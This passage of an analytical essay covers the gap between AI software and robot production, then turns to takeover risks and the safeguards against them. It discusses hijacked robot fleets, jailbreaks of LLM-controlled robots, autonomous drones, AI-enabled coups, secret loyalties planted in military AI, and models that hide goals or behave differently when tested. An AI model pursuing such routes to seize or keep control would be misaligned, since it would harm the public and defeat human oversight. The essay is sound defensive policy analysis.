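Learning could therefore shorten the process as much as a faster start would. It also makes later doublings much quicker than early ones. With n = 3 and a first doubling of one year, the first three doublings take 2.4 years and the next three take 1.2.

These curves cannot continue indefinitely. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, if they were as efficient as human bodies. That is a billion times as many as companies had made by 2025, or about 30 doublings. After those doublings, an initial doubling time of one year would have fallen to about six days if n is 5, nine hours if n is 3, and 0.03 seconds if n is 1. The last figure is absurd, so the curve for n = 1 must break down before then.

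The curves are more believable over the first few doublings, but they mostly come from industries that took years to double their output. Engineers were making discoveries during that time, so some of the savings may have come from research rather than production experience. If so, costs would fall less with each doubling if the number of robots doubled every few months, unless AI sped up the research too. Some things may also get cheaper more slowly than others. If robots became cheap but power stations did not, the number of power stations would limit growth.

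### Forecasts with dates

AI 2027 gives one of the shortest gaps between software and robots, with about a year between superhuman AI and production of a million robots a month. It estimates that the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could buy what it needed from people.

AI 2027 bases this partly on the assumption that a million superintelligent AIs could convert factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War, though the forecasters are "very uncertain" about this. The scenario's notes also compare the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 1.6 times the floor area of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons, so the plant probably weighs less than 600,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about two tons each and 1.5 million tons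 in total, so it produces its own weight in cars in under five months. But the plant buys steel, glass and many parts from other companies, and the comparison leaves out those companies' factories and mines. Binder's method includes them and gives a longer doubling time.

Kokotajlo expects something similar outside the scenario. In Rodriguez's summary, superintelligent AI would invest heavily in robotics once its inability to act on the physical world began to hold it back. It could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, which already work with similar components.

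The same forecasting group has recently brought its software dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculate that AI itself speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speed-up that AI 2027 forecast for five months later. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

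These dates have moved back and forth. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to 75% in July. The November forecast could also be reversed, although it rests on evidence that AI is already speeding up research.

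Neither of the November milestones involves physical work, and the evidence for them does not suggest that anyone can build a gear factory faster. Robots could therefore lag further behind software even if both arrive sooner than people expected. If the forecast date for software moves two years earlier and the date for robots moves only one year earlier, the lag grows by a year.

In early December 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. The site's estimate for when commercially available robots could do an easier job, building a personal computer, was August 2030, but that estimate dates from June, before general language models became much better at controlling robots. Both dates are rough, because only 16 people had answered the question about houses and 19 the one about computers.

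If AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, the forecast date for robots building a house would imply a gap of almost five years. But different people made the two forecasts, and the Metaculus forecasters may expect slower progress in software too. Building one house is also a test of skill, and would be little evidence of how many such robots there were.

Earlier forecasts gave much later dates. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Both questions cover physical as well as mental work and mean almost the same thing, so the 69-year difference mostly reflects the wording. The survey is evidence that researchers expected full automation to take decades, but these two dates don't show how far they expected robots to lag behind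 software.

### From "later" to "much later"

Suppose AI can do all desk work by the end of 2027, and factories are making 230,000 humanoids a year by then, which would continue the recent trend. Reaching 10 million a year would take another 5.4 doublings. That would happen in 2033 if each doubling took a year, in late 2030 if each took six months, and in mid-2031 if the first took a year and the doubling time halved after every three. On these assumptions, robots would lag behind software by roughly three to five years. That is longer than the couple of years Cotra gives in the debate with Lee, and much shorter than the 10 to 20 Lee expects, though Lee has at least 100 million robots in mind.

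The calculation starts at the end of 2027, so it assumes that robots will be skilled enough for mass production as soon as AI can do desk work. Better AI would help robots reach that level. The same models now control robots and write software, and AI researchers could work on robot training, design and simulation at the same time, though some of the research time would still be spent waiting.

Suppose human engineers would need four years to develop a durable robot hand, three for design and programming and one for running prototypes until they wear out. An AI that did the desk work 50 times as fast would finish in 1 + 3/50 = 1.06 years. An infinitely fast AI would save only another three weeks. It could test many hands at once and choose its experiments better, but it would still need time to find out which hands last a year. AI 2027 expects experiments to hold back research even in software.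 In its scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI think 50 times as fast as people, but progress speeds up only about 50-fold because there are too few chips to run all their experiments.

Building factories adds a delay that recurs every few doublings of robot production, because the equipment for a new factory comes from other factories, which may also need to expand. Companies can avoid some of this delay at first by converting car plants, but each plant can be converted only once. A lag of just a few months is therefore hard to believe, unless the AI invents something like working nanotechnology or companies have already built the factories.

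#### Materials and energy

Raw material shortages are less likely to add decades. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so minerals could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. AI 2027 predicts that the robot economy will start with materials from human mines and later mine its own, for instance from the seabed.

Energy is a tighter constraint. Binder thinks that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and that the climate would limit how much coal and gas it could burn. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy that ran on them could not double in a few months. Better panels or fusion power might remove this limit, but somebody would have to develop and build them first.

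#### Rules and the last few jobs

Regulation could cause a longer delay. Binder doubts that it would stop an industrial explosion, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would take the business, and a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. If output doubled every year, a rival with a two-year head start would produce four times as much.

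This argument is strong for the long run but less convincing for the first few years. Advanced chips and precision gears come from a small number of companies in a few countries, so a handful of governments could slow everyone down while the robot economy still depended on those suppliers. Those governments would have to want a slowdown, and so far competition between the United States and China has pushed both countries to build more.

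Binder also considers robots that can do only 19 of every 20 tasks. People could move to the remaining task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people can and will change jobs, but it is a good reason to think that a few tasks robots cannot do would not prevent rapid growth. Those tasks would still prevent an AI from becoming self-sufficient, because an economy 20 times larger would need as many people as before to do them. Robots could therefore transform the economy several years before AI can do without people.

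The lag would last for decades only if something other than ordinary growth held robots back. Robots might stay too fragile or unreliable even after AI had surpassed human engineers, or governments might jointly restrict them and keep the restrictions in place. In Lee's experience, delivery robots worked well but spread slowly, which shows that unexpected practical problems can also last for years. But only human engineers and managers were working on those problems, and a large rise in the value of robot labour would by itself solve some of them, such as thin profits.

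The lag could also shrink if people build robot factories early. On Metaculus, 31 forecasters gave an 80% chance that some organisation or country would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. If such a project begins before AI can control robots well, the production lines could already be running when the software is ready.

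## Drones, vehicles and hijacked robots as a nearer danger

The poor dexterity and shortage of gears that hold back a robot workforce do much less to limit harm from machines people already own, such as drones and self-driving taxis. These machines can kill without dexterity or years of upkeep, so this danger could arrive long before an AI could do without people. How much it matters for takeover depends on how many machines one attacker could control and whether the attacker could turn the damage into lasting power.

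### One software update away

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned American policymakers that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". In their scenario, homes and businesses buy robots because they are useful, and somebody later hacks the software and gives the robots new orders. They compare this to an insider threat, because the robots would already be inside homes, offices and industrial sites with permission.

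They also point out that the drones, vehicles and other mobile robots an AI might use worldwide far outnumber the American government's civilian and military staff. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the comparison is between the whole world's robots and one country's staff, and most of those robots can do very little of what a soldier can.

The worst case requires several conditions to hold at once. The attacker, which might be a hostile state or a misaligned AI acting for itself, would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Vermeer and colleagues define as AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can. The robots would need to move freely, handle objects skilfully, and carry computers powerful enough to run that AI. Many of them would also need to share a flaw, so that a single break-in could reach a large fleet.

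At the end of 2026, these conditions are at very different stages. AGI may be close, if the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right. Millions of skilled, mobile robots are much further off, because factories have made few humanoids and even the best models still fail at ordinary chores.

An attacker has less need for a powerful computer on board each robot than when the RAND paper appeared, because models like GPT-6 Astra can control a robot from a data centre. However, a robot controlled this way stops when somebody cuts its network connection. Remote control is also expensive. At Playground's rate of about $12 for three minutes, directing a million robots at once would cost about $240 million an hour. A small dedicated model would be far cheaper, but it would not be the generally intelligent attacker that Vermeer and colleagues have in mind.

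A shared flaw is more plausible, because a company's robots tend to run much of the same software. If every robot from the largest humanoid maker had the same weakness, an attacker could reach about 20,000 machines. Vermeer and colleagues worry particularly about Chinese dominance of the market, which they think could give China opportunities to spy and commit sabotage. For now, most Chinese humanoids stay in China, so few are in the places that American officials worry about.

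The RAND warning is therefore mainly about a future fleet of robots. Its less extreme scenarios need fewer of these conditions, because a hijacked vehicle can do damage without hands or general intelligence. Vermeer and colleagues rank the harms from intimidation up to catastrophe. They think an individual attacker could cause one event with many deaths, an organised group could cause several such events, and a hostile state could wage something like a general war. They also say recovery could be slow if robots had replaced many of the people who know how to repair damaged services.

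### Getting robots to misbehave

Experiments show that outsiders can get robots controlled by language models to take harmful actions. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) did this with a driving assistant, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog, often with a 100% success rate. They described their attack on the robot dog as the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use, and told the manufacturers before publishing.

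These results are good evidence that a chatbot's safety training does not make a robot safe when the chatbot controls it, but weaker evidence about attacks on whole fleets. The researchers tested one system at a time, and the driving assistant only made plans for recorded video. The language models were also old, such as GPT-3.5, and newer models may be better at refusing. But OpenAI judged in 2026 that its Astra model could break into well-defended computers, and an AI with that ability might not have to trick each robot separately.

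Robots may also be harder to make safe than chatbots. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for the safety of AI in robots, point out that most safety methods work on language, whereas a robot also takes in images and touch and produces movements. In the research they review, safety training on text carried over poorly to other kinds of input, and models that could recognise a danger in the abstract still acted unsafely in a particular scene. On one benchmark, making models reason about safety before acting made them safer but substantially worse at their tasks. A company in a competitive market might be reluctant to accept that loss of performance.

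Robots are also harder to test than chatbots. A chatbot developer can run millions of trial conversations, but nobody can ethically stage every dangerous situation with real people and real robots. Developers could use simulations instead, but Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to notice when a scene looks simulated and perhaps behave differently. This is speculative for robots, although language models already often suspect that they are being tested.

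Perlo and colleagues divide a wider range of harms from embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social risks. Some of the physical harm is accidental. They cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. A robot can also misunderstand a situation without anyone attacking it, for example by putting a full glass on a tilted table.

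Most of these harms have little to do with takeover, but surveillance might contribute to it. Unlike a fixed security camera, a household robot can follow people from room to room and record what they say. Perlo and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use this information to suppress dissent. An AI trying to stay in power could do the same, and the robots would not need dexterous hands to collect the information.

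### How much military drones do on their own

Vermeer and colleagues leave out robots that countries build for war, the machines with the most obvious potential for violence. An "autonomous" drone might fly itself to an area, follow a target that a person has chosen, or choose the target as well. If it does only the first two, a person still decides whom to kill.

The war in Ukraine has made drones and robotic vehicles common. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cites an early assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By January 2026, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), both armies had drones that could increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control, and some completed the last seconds of an attack by themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine's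 Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* still describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration, with people playing a critical part in decisions to attack.

Fully autonomous drones may already have killed people. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test in about mid-2024 in which drones were free to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar with no human oversight, and calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind, "if confirmed".

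Other Ukrainians describe a more cautious policy. In *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), defence companies say the government forbids AI in the final stage of an attack, and a commander says the unit's pilots always make the crucial decisions. This is hard to reconcile with reports of drones finishing attacks alone, though the rule may allow software to keep a drone on course towards a target a person has picked. The article also gives practical reasons why the test was not repeated. Drones that attack everything in an area need careful planning and might kill soldiers on their own side.

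A Swedish trial in January 2026 showed that a small drone can choose a target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. According to *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026), the drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped explosives on it. A person had started the exercise, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

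A drone's task is much easier on a test range than on a battlefield, where soldiers hide and civilians may be nearby. The basic idea isn't new either. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. But the Harpy can locate a radar from its transmissions, while the Swedish drone had to compare different objects and decide which mattered most.

Armies have a strong reason to keep making drones more autonomous, because a drone that needs no radio link to a pilot can carry on when an enemy jams the signal. Small Wars Journal reports plans for a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step. It also notes that no binding international law deals with such weapons, although the United Nations has called for a ban. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous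 drones* that battlefield incentives will remove people from targeting entirely.

A more autonomous drone can fly without a radio link, which makes it hard to jam or hijack in flight but also means its owners can't call it back. The software on a small drone is also unlikely to pursue goals of its own. The greater danger is in the systems that choose missions for thousands of drones, because whoever controls those systems controls the drones without breaking into each one. In October 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. That would matter more for takeover than drones steering themselves for the last few seconds of flight.

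### Soldiers as a check on power

Armies also matter because soldiers can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need other people to fight, run the government and keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. If machines that obey one person could replace those people, a leader would no longer have to win them over.

A coup is easier to carry out when fewer people have to cooperate. Suppose it needs 100 unit commanders, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If automation reduces the number of commanders to five, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. These figures are only an illustration, because real coups can survive some refusals and officers watch what their colleagues do. But Alt and colleagues describe a similar change, in which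 the number of people who have to agree to a coup falls from thousands to a few at the top.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military AI put the leader's orders above the law. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to one person and have them pass that loyalty on to the systems they help design, including military robots that behave well in security tests. Researchers have already built language models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, though only as demonstrations. Finally, someone with exclusive access to AI that was very good at hacking could use it to seize an army's existing robots.

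Coup plotters might not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. This makes military robots relevant to takeover long before they could replace every soldier. A coup can also succeed within days, so the robots would not have to run for years without human maintenance.

There are two reasons not to treat this as an immediate danger. First, Davidson and colleagues are discussing AI far more capable than that of 2025, including AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons design and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. The drones in Ukraine cannot search a building, guard prisoners or run a checkpoint. Second, people still have to transport, arm and launch the drones, and those people could refuse to help with a coup, just as infantry could.

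A coup that leaves people in charge is also not an AI takeover, but it could lead to one. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters might unknowingly rely on misaligned AI systems, which could help with the coup and then seize power for themselves. Seizing power would be easier at that point, because the plotters would already have replaced the human soldiers who might have defended them. A misaligned AI could also take over the military machines directly, without human plotters, but it would then have to hide its plans from everyone.

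### From damage to lasting control

A fleet of hijacked machines could do terrible damage and still leave humans in control. Vehicles and drones run out of fuel or battery power, and people can ground the ones that have not been used. If an AI seized a million single-use drones and used 50,000 a day, it would run out after 20 days unless people or other machines kept supplying it. An open attack would also destroy the trust that gave the AI access to the machines, and Vermeer and colleagues expect a massive effort afterwards to find and fix the failures.

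Self-driving cars are also few compared with ordinary ones and concentrated in certain cities, which limits the danger from hijacking them. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee said that Waymo's technology basically worked but that it would take years for most taxis to become driverless, partly because factories and regulatory approval take time. This protection weakens as companies sell more self-driving cars.

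Military machines are more dangerous, because they are made to overcome resistance and some are hard to stop once started. Lee's Understanding AI essay treats them as the exception to its relaxed view of takeover, but does not explain how they would hold power after an attack. They might be able to destroy a government but not replace it.

In the more convincing takeover scenarios, the AI controls people as well as machines. An AI that already advised a government, ran its computer systems and had supporters in the army might need force for only a few days, perhaps to stop anyone from shutting it down. Afterwards, it could rely on human police, officials and workers, as it would in a takeover without robots. Drones could decide whether the takeover succeeded, but most of it would have happened through software and institutions.

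The evidence for serious harm is much stronger than the evidence for takeover. Researchers have made robots misbehave and armies already use partly autonomous drones, but nobody has seized a large fleet of either or used one to hold power. A military coup that relies on AI is the closest takeover scenario, because it needs neither dexterous hands nor self-sufficiency. But it needs armed forces that have handed a large share of their work to machines, and as of 2026 none had done so.

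### Keeping people in control of machines

Lee proposes "physicalism", the view that people should prevent a takeover by keeping firm control of the physical world. Lee contrasts this with the "singularist" focus on giving a superintelligence the right goals, and argues that limiting the harm a hostile AI can do is easier than making sure none ever exists. Some AIs will have criminal or hostile owners even if researchers learn how to align them.

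Lee would keep the computers that run power stations and pipelines on separate networks, with workers on site in control. Self-driving cars might have a manual override, and if nobody could make them secure, governments might limit how many were on the road. Human operators would keep control of military drones. Most of these measures would also protect against criminals and foreign governments, so they would be worth taking even if no AI ever turned hostile.

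#### Specialised robots and secure updates

Vermeer and colleagues propose a more detailed plan, arranged as a pyramid. The base is safe design, such as software that sends a faulty robot somewhere it can do no harm. Above that are rules on physical security and cybersecurity. At the top are laws, including liability for manufacturers and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities. Vermeer and colleagues would ban civilian robots that combine weapons, broad abilities and AGI, but they accept that most other bans would have real economic costs.

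One proposed safeguard is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never handles objects does not need hands, and one that helps elderly people might need only a weak grip. Even a clever hijacker can do much less with a vacuum cleaner than with a humanoid. But investors want general-purpose humanoids because one machine could do many jobs, and that versatility would also make it more useful to an attacker.

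Other proposals would protect robots from hostile updates. Robots could accept new software only while plugged into an authorised station, and reject wireless signals except from approved controllers. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keeping AGI out of robots' operating systems and using narrower AI to steer them. Both ideas became harder to adopt in 2026, because the most promising new controllers are general language models that work over a network. A government that wanted these rules would now have to ban or carefully license controllers that robot companies are eager to sell.

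Network connections create a dilemma even without general models. An owner needs some way to stop a robot that has gone wrong, but Alt and colleagues warn that a permanent link gives attackers a way in. Without a link, stopping a fleet means sending people to warehouses, hospitals and homes. If 500 technicians could each disable 20 robots a day, disabling 100,000 would take them ten days. Vermeer and colleagues would allow an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers. That seems a sensible compromise, though a sufficiently capable AI might break into the channel too.

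#### Gaps in the law

Existing law covers some machines much better than others. Perlo and colleagues compared the rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, mostly for civilian machines. The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight, and a British law from 2024 makes a company legally responsible while its car drives itself. Cars are relatively easy to regulate because they stay on roads, but a general-purpose robot might go into homes, shops and schools, and none of the three jurisdictions has a suitable process for certifying that it is safe there. Laboratories that check the safety of machine parts lack the expertise to test an AI.

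Perlo and colleagues recommend compulsory safety testing before companies deploy such robots, clearer liability, and better monitoring afterwards. They also ask whether anyone should allow robots to build other robots, a question that bears directly on takeover. No government they studied has a clear policy on it. Meanwhile, an American executive order from June 2025 will make it easier to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

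#### Dividing control of military AI

To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power. Independent experts would check the systems for secret loyalties. Using several suppliers would also help against hijacking, since a flaw in one company's software would not affect the other companies' machines. It would help less if all the suppliers built on the same language model.

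Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while taking power, but they still think the safeguards would reduce the risk substantially. Several people would have to agree to remove some of them, and leaders who never see a clear opportunity for a coup may never seriously consider one.

#### Limits that an AI could remove

A similar objection applies to physicalism. A reader commenting on Lee's essay pointed out that limits an AI can change aren't limits, though the reader thought people could solve this problem. An AI that had already won through software might control the companies that approve updates, the officials who enforce the bans and the experts who inspect the robots. The AI in AI 2027 doesn't need to break such rules, because governments relax them for it.

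This objection is strong against rules that exist only in software or law, but weaker against physical limits. A software update can't give a vacuum cleaner arms or make a weak motor strong, and even an AI that controlled a government would have to order new machines and wait for factories to make them. A world full of specialised robots would therefore give people more time to notice and resist than one full of humanoids.

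Dexterous robots could undermine even physical safeguards. Alt and colleagues point out that a robot with access to its own hardware might be able to remove its safety mechanisms, or those of other robots. A machine that can repair another machine can probably also disconnect its emergency stop. Physical safeguards are most reliable while robots are clumsy, because the skills that would let robots replace human workers would also make the safeguards easier to remove.

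Physicalism also works only if people keep choosing it. Businesses save money when they automate, and armies fear losing to an enemy whose drones react faster than a human can. Lee assumes the change will take decades, leaving plenty of time to reconsider. If it takes only a few years, people will have to decide which machines to keep under human control before they have much experience living with them. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to set up the necessary institutions now, while robot designs and standards are still fairly cheap to change.
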